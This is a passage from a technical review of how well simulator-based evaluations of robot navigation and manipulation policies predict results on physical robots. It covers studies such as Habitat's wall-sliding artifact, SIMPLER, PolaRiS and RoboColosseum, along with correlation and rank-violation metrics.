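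A robot's performance can also drop over a day of testing. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy through nine rounds of 50 trials, which took about 11 hours. Scores were similar for the first seven rounds and then fell, which the team attributes to overheating motors in an arm that costs less than $3,500. A new policy tested in the eighth round could have looked worse than the old one even if it was just as good. AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

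Other groups design tasks that need no learned reset. armnet offers a public pair of small arms that press spring-loaded buttons on a box. The buttons pop back up, and sensors in the box record success. Each run has 20 trials, which is enough to identify a policy that doesn't work but not to tell two good ones apart.

### RoboColosseum and RoboColiseum

RoboColosseum, which tests on physical robots, is easily confused with RoboColiseum, a Chinese simulation platform also from 2026. Sina Tech's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reports that RoboColiseum was released on 14 August and has 78 simulated tasks. The platform's October report ranked Claude Opus 5.5 (76.28) ahead of GPT-6 Astra (75.99), with two specialized robot policies above both. In a side experiment that did not count towards the ranking, the developers let Astra control a physical two-armed robot. It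 stacked blocks and folded a towel but could not finish a longer clothes-folding task.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the National University of Singapore, Hugging Face and others, extends RoboArena's paired comparisons to four kinds of robot: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and the Unitree G1 humanoid. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, evaluators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models.

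Nguyen and colleagues think that networks of students and volunteers are hard to sustain, so they hired up to 30 full-time operators. Including a second set of tests on fixed tasks, the staff ran nearly 14,000 trials in 41 days, about 340 a day. A single AutoEval cell can run more trials a day, but only on the same one or two tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the partners plan to publish every trial, including the failures, which would let outsiders check the scoring.

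The ranking method uses each policy's success or failure as well as the vote between the two policies. The chance that a policy succeeds is σ(ability − difficulty), and the initial difficulty estimate comes from the evaluator's rating of the task from 1 to 10. The estimate rises if both policies fail and falls if both succeed, whereas a vote alone would record a tie in both cases.

The number of comparisons was large, but the rankings were only partly stable. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the policies separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of policy pairs in the same order on the Franka and YAM arms, but only 59% on the SO-101, against 50% for guessing. Matching the full data's order for 90% of pairs took about 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons, and matching it for 95% took about 4,750. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to test next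 reduced the 1,100 to between 400 and 500. RoboArena's smaller pool needed only about 100 comparisons for a good ranking, perhaps because its policies differed more in performance.

In the second set of tests, every policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations of each task before operators ran it 25 times. Each robot had five tasks of its own, and these are the average success rates:

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
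|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

G0.5 ranks last on the Franka arm and second on the YAM arms. The tasks also differ, so the robot may not be the only cause, but a ranking on one robot is a poor guide to the ranking on another. RoboArena uses only the Franka arm. *RoboDojo* runs its 18 physical tasks on three robot types, and *RoboChallenge* (2025) opened a hosted fleet of robots to online testing. Tests on physical robots still need supervision. On the YAM arms, operators stopped GR00T N1.7 for safety after nine trials of the microwave task and LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial of the drawer task, and scored the remaining trials as zeros.

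The open comparisons and the tests after extra training also produced different rankings. Across three kinds of robot, only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, no better than chance. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five in the open comparisons and first after training. The starting versions of the policies, the tasks and the scoring all differed, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong. Anyone checking a simulator against a physical ranking therefore has to say which physical test they mean.

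### A laboratory table as a model of a home

Tests on physical robots don't rely on simulated physics, but their designers still decide what to include. Zhou and colleagues kept a lamp over each station to keep the light constant, and the Toyota team used stored pictures to reproduce its starting states. These choices make comparisons fairer but make the test less like a real kitchen, where the light changes and dishes may be lying around. When the Toyota team used robot stations or objects that were missing from the training data, success rates fell on most tasks.

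RoboColosseum gives an idea of how large the effect could be. After training on demonstrations from the same site and robot, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of its Franka trials. In the open comparisons, where evaluators made up tasks in ordinary places, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category. The difference is partly because the evaluators chose hard tasks. Policies succeeded 31% of the time on tasks the evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Even the open comparisons are easier than unattended work in a real home, because an operator picks a task that looks feasible, sets out the objects and stands ready to stop the arm.

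## Do simulated rankings hold on a real robot? Evidence from navigation

Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs would fail when moved from a simulated robot to a real one. Kadian and colleagues tested a milder doubt, that the better of two policies in simulation might not be the better one on a real robot. They ran the same navigation policies in a room and in a scanned copy of it in the simulator.

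Their measure of predictivity is the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. Each policy has a score sᵢ in simulation and a score rᵢ on the robot, and the SRCC is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A policy that is above average in both settings, or below average in both, raises the SRCC. The score can be the success rate or SPL, which also accounts for route length. Researchers can change a simulator's settings, retest the policies in simulation and see whether the SRCC rises, without running the robot again.

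As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* points out, Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and it does not directly test the ranking. Kadian and colleagues therefore also report how many pairs of policies the simulator put in the wrong order.

### A room and its scanned copy

The tests took place in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, with tall cardboard boxes as obstacles in three layouts of increasing difficulty. The team scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, drove five routes in each layout, with the same starting points and headings as its simulated counterpart. Nine policies were each tested three times on every route, for 405 physical runs and 405 simulated ones. The physical runs took about six minutes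 each, or 40.5 hours in total, while all the simulated runs together took under a minute.

The nine policies had each trained for 500 million steps in simulated buildings that did not include this room. They differed in their cameras and in their simulator settings during training. Because no perfect position sensor exists indoors, the team replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which located the robot to within about 7 cm. Wheel and motion sensors alone were off by about 40 cm, twice the 20 cm allowed for reaching the goal.

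Kadian and colleagues first used essentially the settings of the 2019 Habitat challenge. The SRCC was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely. When the policies were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulator and robot. Random guessing would get about 18 pairs wrong, so the simulated ranking carried some information, but not enough to identify the best policy.

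### How agents gained from sliding along walls

Much of the trouble came from what Habitat did when an agent hit something:

1. The agent touches a wall and tries to move 0.25 m forward, at an angle of, say, 30 degrees to the wall.
2. Habitat does not stop it. It keeps the part of the movement that runs along the wall, so the agent slides about 0.22 m.
3. Habitat records the distance as a straight line between the positions before and after the step. If the agent slid around a corner, that line passes through the obstacle.
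4. The recorded path is then shorter than any route a robot could drive, and SPL rewards short paths.

If the shortest possible route is 6 m and the agent covers 7 m, but corner-cutting takes 0.8 m off the recorded length, its SPL for that trial is 6/6.2, or 0.97, when it should be 6/7, or 0.86. SPL cannot exceed 1, so the shortcut mainly hides wasted distance elsewhere on the route. Sliding also raises the success rate, because an agent that steers badly slides past obstacles that should stop it.

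On the real robot, a bump sensor stops the motors on contact, so a policy that relies on sliding drives into a box and stays there. Kadian and colleagues ended a run after 40 collisions, because by then the robot was usually stuck. Like Habitat, several other simulators and game engines allowed sliding, because it makes movement smooth for a person at the controls.

### Results with sliding off

The team then tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no movement error. The SRCC rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. These are the SPL scores in the laboratory room:

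| Camera | Movement error in training | Sliding in training | Robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | half | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | full | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | none | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | half | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | full | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
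| Depth estimated from colour | none | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | half | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | full | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | none | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The remaining reversals are also milder. With sliding on, the simulator preferred a policy that was 0.20 worse on the robot, and with sliding off the worst such mistake was 0.09. (The MMRV, which penalizes misorderings by their size, falls from about 0.11 to 0.04.)

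With sliding off, the simulator's absolute scores were also close to the robot's, within 0.04 for the six policies that used a true depth camera or plain colour images. Its scores were 0.08 to 0.16 too low for all three policies that estimate depth from colour, possibly because the estimator worked better on real photographs than on images of a scan.

### Nine policies in one room

Correlations based on nine points are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 0.4 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844 and about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, so the two overlap. The case against sliding is stronger than these intervals alone would suggest, because the team found agents doing it and could explain why it helped them. It is much less certain how well the corrected simulator predicts results on the real robot.

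Kadian and colleagues also tuned the simulator on the same nine policies they used to report its predictivity. They tried 22 combinations of settings and reported the best result, which will somewhat overstate it. A fairer test would fix the settings first and then use new policies and a new room.

The choice of zero movement error is also suspicious, because real wheels slip. The team concluded that its error model, taken from the robot's software library, may not have matched the conditions in the room. Zero error may therefore have come out best only because that model was wrong. The redesigned Habitat challenge of 2020 included movement noise anyway.

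*Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis on robot navigation, objects that the room was too simple, with large boxes, an even floor, and no doors or other bottlenecks. Kadian and colleagues chose boxes because both the camera and the laser scanner could detect them. They argued that the room was complex enough for judging a simulator, though not for measuring how well a robot navigates.

Their own data give the objection some support. They also ran the nine policies in simulated Gibson buildings, without testing the robot in the real ones. The correlation between those SPL scores and the robot's scores in the laboratory was about 0.74 with sliding on and only 0.24 with sliding off. The simulated buildings therefore predicted the robot's performance less well under the more realistic rule, sliding off, although with nine policies this could be luck. The three policies trained with sliding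 did reasonably well on the robot among the boxes in the laboratory, but they were among the bottom four in the Gibson buildings with sliding off. They probably had little chance to get stuck in the laboratory because it had few obstacles.

The high correlation therefore applies to a simulated copy of the room where the robot was tested, and it depends on the quality of that copy. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%.

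### Mirroring the real setup

Public benchmarks rarely copy any particular laboratory. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this mismatch in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. A pre-trained visual representation is a neural network, trained on a large collection of images, that turns a camera image into numbers a policy can use. The team compared five of them on three robots across five tasks: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle, opening a drawer and navigating to a place shown in a photograph. The physical experiments took 110 hours.

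For the four tasks other than navigation, the SRCC between the robot results and CortexBench, a standard benchmark suite, was −0.475, meaning that higher benchmark scores tended to go with lower scores on the robot. The team then simulated its own tasks, matching the laboratory's camera positions and the number of demonstrations used for the real policies. It also tested the last version of each policy from training, because finding the version with the best validation score, as CortexBench does, would take far too long on a physical robot. With these changes the SRCC rose to 0.895.

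The contrast is partly due to differences between the tasks. CortexBench, for example, uses a different robot to open the drawer, so a poor match is unsurprising. The 0.895 correlation also overstates how well the simulation ranks the representations. Each of its 20 points is one representation on one task, and all five representations did well at reaching (80% to 100%) and badly at pushing the cube (31% to 46%), both in simulation and in reality. Much of the correlation therefore comes from reaching being easier than pushing. Within each task, the correlation is between 0.66 and 0.79, based on only five points.

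These experiments also used different policies in each setting, trained on simulated demonstrations for the simulator and real demonstrations for the robots, so the result concerns the choice of representation. When the team moved the simulation-trained policies to the robots, most failed. All five had reached the target position in at least 80% of simulated trials, but they never did so on the real arm.

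Navigation was the exception. The team trained those policies in simulated homes and ran them unchanged in a real apartment and its simulated replica:

| Representation | Simulated success | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 35% | 10% |
| R3M | 25% | 20% |
| CLIP | 39% | 20% |
| MVP | 60% | 50% |
| VC-1 Base | 61% | 60% |
| VC-1 Large | 60% | 90% |

The simulation results distinguished the three weak policies from the three strong ones, but not the strong ones from each other. The robot results could not distinguish the strong ones with any confidence either, because each policy had only ten physical runs. If two policies were equally good, a gap as wide as nine successes against five would still occur about one time in seven.

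Silwal and colleagues also tested eight variants of VC-1, which differed in size and training, and found that the simulated ranking did not predict the physical one. The variant with the lowest simulated success, 47%, succeeded in 90% of its physical runs, while one that scored 75% in simulation succeeded in only 10%. The correlation over the eight was about −0.3. That value is uncertain because the paper gives different simulated figures elsewhere for what appear to be two of the same variants, but the gap between 90% and 10% is too large to be explained by chance over ten runs.

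### Scanning the room with a phone

Researchers can now make a simulated copy of a room without a special camera. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each and turned the recordings into scenes for Habitat. They tested six policies on a robot in one of the rooms, a lounge, with ten pairs of start and goal positions per policy. The SRCC was between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on the reconstruction.

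That is higher than Kadian and colleagues found, but this was an easier test. The policies' real success rates ranged from 10% to 70%, and policies that differ so much are easy to rank in simulation. Four of the six had also been trained in reconstructions of the lounge before being tested.

A simulated copy of a room can be a poor test of a policy trained in that copy. Chhablani and colleagues trained two further policies from scratch, each in only one reconstruction of the lounge. Each was nearly perfect in its own reconstruction, but in the real lounge one succeeded half the time and the other in one run out of ten.

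The study also partly repeats the apartment experiment. One policy had succeeded in 90% of Silwal's physical runs. A policy trained with the same recipe succeeded in 50% of runs in the lounge. Chhablani and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the lounge looking unlike the homes in the training data, but with ten runs per policy, chance could again have contributed.

### Contact rules in newer agents

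Sliding persisted in navigation research after 2020. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the contact rule for three recent agents that follow written route instructions, keeping the routes and the success criterion the same.

| Agent | Success with sliding | Success when contact blocks movement | Collisions per 100 steps, with sliding | Collisions per 100 steps, blocked |
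|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% | 23 | 68 |
| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% | 25 | 78 |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% | 9 | 34 |

DualVLN is best under both rules, but the order of the other two changes. With sliding, JanusVLN leads StreamVLN by less than a point, which is within the noise for a test of 1,839 routes. With blocked contact, StreamVLN leads by 5.5 points, which is outside the noise. He and colleagues add that the drop under blocked contact does not make every success with sliding spurious, because a blocked agent also sees different images from then on.

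They then trained a version of DualVLN, called VeSTA, to avoid contact. In simulation with blocked contact, VeSTA had 13 collisions per 100 steps, against 34 for DualVLN, and nearly the same success rate. On a four-legged robot, VeSTA reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 runs, against 33 of 60 for DualVLN. VeSTA therefore did better on the robot as well as in simulation, but the 95% interval for the difference on the robot is about −4 to 31 percentage points.

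Blocking all movement on contact can also be too strict, since a real robot that brushes a door frame may recover. *GASE* (2026), a system for rebuilding real places in simulation, reports that a navigation agent succeeded less often in the simulator than on the robot, and attributes this to the simulator's stricter collisions. The contact rule alone can thus make simulated success rates too high or too low. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) argues more broadly that most benchmarks for instruction-following robots assume an ideal wheeled or point-like agent and ignore the robot's actual body.

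### The same order with a different gap

JanusVLN has also run on a physical robot, in tests by researchers at Tongji University for *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They gave it and a second system, CLASH, the same 100 tasks in ten places, including a library, cafés and a garden. Any collision ended the run.

| System | Published success in simulation | Success on the robot | Runs with a collision |
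|---|---|---|---|
| CLASH | 66% | 51% | 7% |
| JanusVLN | 61% | 22% | 51% |

The 22% is close to the 24.8% that JanusVLN scored when He and colleagues blocked movement on contact. The buildings and instructions were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But half of JanusVLN's physical runs ended in a collision, so contact probably explains much of the drop.

CLASH won in both settings, but its lead grew from 5 points to 29. Part of the increase reflects hardware, since CLASH had a panoramic camera and a laser scanner to steer around obstacles, while JanusVLN had a single forward-facing colour camera. The ranking reversed on the ten tasks whose instructions required the robot to turn back partway, where JanusVLN succeeded twice and CLASH never did.

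Smaller differences are harder to check. *VLAN* (2026), a benchmark for accessible navigation, compared seven vision-language models on 30 real routes and found that they ranked in largely the same order as in simulation. Its developers reasonably call this result preliminary, since the top three models scored 27%, 28% and 30%.

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) had already found the same widening gap when it tested robots that search for an object in unfamiliar homes. A modular system, which builds a map and uses learning for only some of its parts, succeeded in 81% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones. A single network trained to turn camera images into actions fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, mainly because real images looked different from simulated ones. The ranking from simulation held, but the gap between the two systems grew from 4 percentage points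 to 67.

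## Testing manipulation policies trained on real data in a physics simulator

Nearly all the navigation policies in these experiments were trained in simulators. Builders of general-purpose robot arms usually train a policy on recordings of people steering real arms, then test it in a simulator that was not used in training.

One reason to test policies in a simulator is the number of tests needed. A policy that should follow any reasonable instruction, rather than only stack cups, needs testing on many tasks, with many objects, in many rooms. Thirty tasks in ten settings, with 50 trials of each combination, come to 15,000 trials. RoboColosseum's full-time staff ran about 340 trials a day, so they would need about six weeks to test one version of one policy, and developers keep producing new versions.

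The other reason is that such a policy has had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, unlike the navigation agents that slid along walls. But developers who compare fifty versions in one simulator and keep the best may still end up with a version that happens to suit the simulator's flaws.

### How SIMPLER imitates a real test

Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER, released in 2024, to rank policies correctly, not to replace physical tests or reproduce a robot's behaviour exactly. Exact copies of real scenes take 3D artists a great deal of work, so the team sought a simulator only realistic enough for its results to track the robot's. SIMPLER copies two existing test setups. One uses a Google robot that picks up cans and opens drawers, and the other uses the WidowX, a small arm with a large public collection of recordings. Other researchers have since audited SimplerEnv, the software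 released with SIMPLER.

They first matched how the arm moves by tuning the simulated arm's stiffness and damping against a small sample of recorded motions from public datasets. A search program looked for the values that minimized the gripper's errors in position and angle, in three rounds with a narrower range each time. They had to do this even though they knew the real controller's settings, because with those settings the simulated gripper missed a Coke can that the real one had picked up.

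Next they matched the simulated camera images to the real ones. They took the first frame of a real test video, erased the robot and the loose objects with a photo-editing tool, and used the result as a backdrop. The simulator labels which pixels belong to the arm, the objects and the cabinet, so a program can draw those pixels over the photograph.

The simulated objects still looked artificial, so the team projected photographs of the real objects onto them and copied the real arm's colours onto the simulated arm. The Google robot's arm seems to change colour as it moves, so they made four versions of the simulated arm and averaged the results.

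To see which of these visual steps mattered, they tested three policies on the drawer tasks with different combinations:

| What the simulator matched | MMRV | Average gap between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Cabinet and arm colours, no photograph | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Photograph only | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Photograph and cabinet | 0.142 | 25 points |
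| Photograph, cabinet and arm | 0.050 | 14 points |

A partly matched scene could be worse than an unmatched one. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform worse when parts of an image do not fit together, such as a photographed cabinet next to an arm that looks computer-generated. With only three policies, swapping two in the ranking is enough to change the MMRV this much, so the gap in success rates is stronger evidence.

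They took much less care over the physics. They got typical densities from GPT-4 or web searches and chose friction values by material. When they varied the can's mass, the friction of the gripper's fingers and the friction of the drawers over plausible ranges, success rates changed by up to 15 points, but simulated and real results still correlated well. Running the can task and another tabletop task in Isaac Sim, a different simulator, also gave a good correlation. These findings apply to rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate. The team did not test cloth or liquids.

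### The mean maximum rank violation

Li and colleagues introduced the MMRV because Pearson correlation is unstable when policies are about equally good, and because a simulator can order every policy correctly and still get a mediocre correlation if the points lie on a curve. In symbols, where Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders i and j differently from the robot, otherwise 0

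MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 50% and 45%, and two invented simulators each put one pair in the wrong order. A policy's charge is its largest violation:

| Policy | Robot | Simulator C | Its charge | Simulator D | Its charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
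| MMRV | | | 0.033 | | 0.20 |

Simulator C swaps two policies that differ by only 5 points on the robot, and someone who trusted it would still install the best policy. Simulator D ranks policy 2 first, and installing that policy would lower real success by 30 points. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.5 for both simulators.

The MMRV also has a weakness, because its range depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. For these three policies, a simulator that completely reversed their order would score only 0.33, and one in which every policy failed every time would score 0.22. If the three real success rates were within 3 percentage points of one another, no simulator could score worse than 0.03. A low MMRV is therefore informative only when the real success rates differ substantially.

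### SIMPLER against the robots

For the Google robot, Li and colleagues compared six policies on three kinds of task. Three were snapshots of RT-1, an early general-purpose policy, taken at the beginning of its training, 15% of the way through and at the end. The others were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base, which were trained on recordings from many robots. The study covered about 1,500 trials, including those on the WidowX.

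The team also tried an easier method that needs no simulator. It measures validation error, the average squared difference between a policy's predicted actions and those in recordings kept out of its training.

| Method | Measure | Pick up a can | Move one object near another | Open or close a drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Pearson | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| SIMPLER | MMRV | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
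| Validation error | Pearson | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Validation error | MMRV | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.306 | 0.375 |

Choosing a policy by its validation error would often have meant choosing the wrong one. This is probably because validation error counts every moment equally, although a centimetre of error matters little while the arm is crossing the table and a great deal when the fingers close. On the WidowX, SIMPLER ranked the policies correctly on all but one task.

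The simulator also showed some of the policies' weaknesses. In real-world tests, the success rates of two RT-1 versions fell by 4% on average when the table had new plain colours and by 25% when it had new patterns. In SIMPLER, they fell by 2% and 24%.

SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had tested for: Octo-Base was sensitive to the colours of the robot's arm. In simulation, it never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the adjusted versions. RT-1-X was much less sensitive. To check this on a real robot, the team wrapped its arm in several kinds of gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

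The same result shows that a single simulated success rate may mean little. Octo-Base's success rate rose from 0% to 29.3% with no change to the task or the physics. Anyone who had tested it only with the original arm would have concluded that it could not do the task.

### Scanned scenes and wrist cameras

SIMPLER's photographic backdrop works only for a fixed camera. Most newer policies also use a wrist camera, whose view changes whenever the robot's arm moves. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the photograph with a three-dimensional reconstruction.

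Somebody films the scene for two to five minutes and films the robot separately. A program then uses Gaussian splatting to represent each one as many small coloured discs, adjusting the discs until the rendered images match the video. The program also extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine and attaches the robot's discs to the links of its arm so they move together. Another model turns a few photographs of each object into a 3D copy. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

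The team built simulated copies of six real scenes at two institutions and tested four vision-language-action models, running 20 physical and 50 simulated trials per policy in each scene. The Pearson correlation between simulated and physical scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, with a low of 0.81. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.9 in one scene has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to almost 1, so the agreement across six scenes is more convincing than the result from any one of them. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the policies' scores on RoboArena, a public ranking based on blind comparisons of physical trials.

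LIBERO, the older simulated benchmark, was much less useful for comparing these policies. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95% there after extra training, although their performance on the robot ranged from poor to good. An open-source learned video simulator also misranked them, with an MMRV of 0.22.

### Whether fine-tuning changes the policy under test

PolaRiS reached these correlations only after fine-tuning every policy for 1,000 steps on a mix of the policy's original training data and about 350 demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulator. Without this fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. The paper attributes this to small visual differences between simulated and real scenes, such as missing shadows between objects. An experiment in which a policy controlled a real robot while seeing simulated images supported this explanation.

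Strictly speaking, the simulated score is for the fine-tuned network, not the one its developers released. Jain and colleagues can reasonably defend this because the demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, with different objects and tasks. They could teach a policy what simulated images look like, but not how to do the test tasks. Adding demonstrations of the test tasks did not help much.

The test may still favour networks that adapt quickly to simulated images. Fine-tuning could also fix a weakness that matters on the robot, such as sensitivity to lighting. And because the policy has now trained in the simulator, if only briefly, the method loses some of the protection that made this kind of test attractive. The team found that fine-tuning for too long lowered the correlation again, so the figure of 0.9 applies to the simulator together with this particular fine-tuning procedure. The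 method also requires the policy's weights, so it cannot test a model that a company offers only over the internet.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares amounts of fine-tuning in REALM, a simulator built to match the DROID robot setup. Each policy received 5, 10 or 20 simulated demonstrations per task. Ten worked best, raising the average Pearson correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halving the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. After fine-tuning, some policies did worse on some tasks, such as stacking a cube, so the benefit did not come just from higher scores. With 20 demonstrations the ranking was still reasonable, but the policies no longer reacted to changes as they did on the real robot. They became less sensitive to differently worded instructions, for example, so the fine-tuning hid a weakness.

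### Five recent policies in three simulators

Before fine-tuning in REALM, *A Practical Recipe* compared it with SIMPLER and VLA-Arena. The comparison tested five recent policies on up to nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical trials. It also varied four factors: the lighting and image quality, the positions of things, the wording of the instruction, and the objects to be handled.

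| Simulator | Physics software | Average Pearson | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Isaac Sim | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | MuJoCo | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | SAPIEN | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's 0.402 is far below the 0.924 of two years earlier. Part of the gap is due to one policy, GR00T N1.6, which SIMPLER ranked second or third of the five under each kind of change it could simulate, but which came fourth once and last twice on the robot. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SIMPLER, because the physical trials used a Franka arm, whereas Li and colleagues had matched their environments to two other robots. SIMPLER also could not simulate the change of objects or two of the tasks.

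The averages also hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the physical trials when the instruction changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the lighting and image quality changed. Each physical success rate is based on roughly 45 trials, so some of the real rankings could be wrong.

To check whether mismatched objects caused the differences between simulators, the team replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same. They conclude that the quality of the simulator matters more than the exact object. But the substitutes are all long and roughly banana-shaped, so the test provides little evidence about mugs or plates.

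### Weak and strong policies in the same comparison

The difference between 0.924 and 0.402 may also come from the choice of policies. Li and colleagues included a version of RT-1 from the beginning of training, which could do very little. Almost any simulator will rank such a policy below the finished version, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let s be the standard deviation of the policies' real success rates, and e the standard deviation of the simulator's errors, leaving aside any constant error. If the errors are unrelated to the success rates, the correlation is about

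r = s / √(s² + e²)

The correlation r between simulated and real success rates depends on how much the policies differ as well as on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, r is about 0.95 when the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, and about 0.45 when that standard deviation is 5 points. A developer choosing between two good versions of the same policy is in the second situation.

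This means that correlations from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar policies. SIMPLER's original result is still useful, because the simulator could tell a good policy from a bad one, which validation error could not do reliably. Studies would be more informative if they reported the size of the simulator's errors along with the correlation.

### Correlations without matching scenes

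*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, assembled more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments, mostly generated by programs and not designed to copy the places where the physical robots had worked. The researchers tested policies without fine-tuning them on the benchmark. Simulated success rates for picking up objects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results on 752 picking tasks from RoboArena. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer physical trials.

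This result may be compatible with that of PolaRiS, even though policies there needed fine-tuning before the simulator could rank them. An odd shadow in one copied kitchen can affect one policy more than another, but over thousands of different scenes such effects should partly cancel out. Picking up an object is also a simple task. The real-world score gave credit for partial success, while the simulator required a lift of at least 1 cm, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable, even though they are correlated.

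The results in MolmoSpaces also depended on how the instructions were worded. π0.5, the newest of the π policies in the study, normally led its predecessor π0 by 14 points. When Kim and colleagues used wording that was common in the policies' training recordings, the lead shrank to less than 1 point.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.96 too, but it measures something else. X Square Robot is a company that makes both robots and robot policies, and X2Real is its simulated benchmark. To check it, the company rebuilt in simulation a booth that it had used for physical tests. It then ran Wall-OSS-0.5, one of its own models, which had trained on no simulated data, on eight tasks in both places. Over five general tasks, such as putting spoons in a bowl or sorting blocks by colour, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96. When the company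 added three tasks that need precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, it fell to 0.74. (The abstract's figure of 0.84 is for a score that counts partial progress.)

This experiment tests only one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, and each point is a task. A high correlation therefore means that tasks that were hard for the policy on the robot were also hard for it in the simulator. It does not show whether the simulator ranks different policies correctly. X2Real also publishes a ranking of four policies, with an unreleased model from the same company in first place, but the paired experiment does not test whether that ranking is correct.

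### Success rates that are too low

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) found that a simulator ranked policies correctly but understated their success. They had reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video, mainly to generate training data, but they first checked the reconstruction with three policies trained on real demonstrations. The tasks were to put a block in a bowl and to put a banana and a peach on a plate. They used the same arrangements of objects in the simulator and on the robot.

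The simulator ranked the three policies correctly on both tasks, so the MMRV was 0, and the Pearson correlations were 0.98 and 0.99. With only three policies, unrelated results would give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, although this is much less likely to happen on both tasks.

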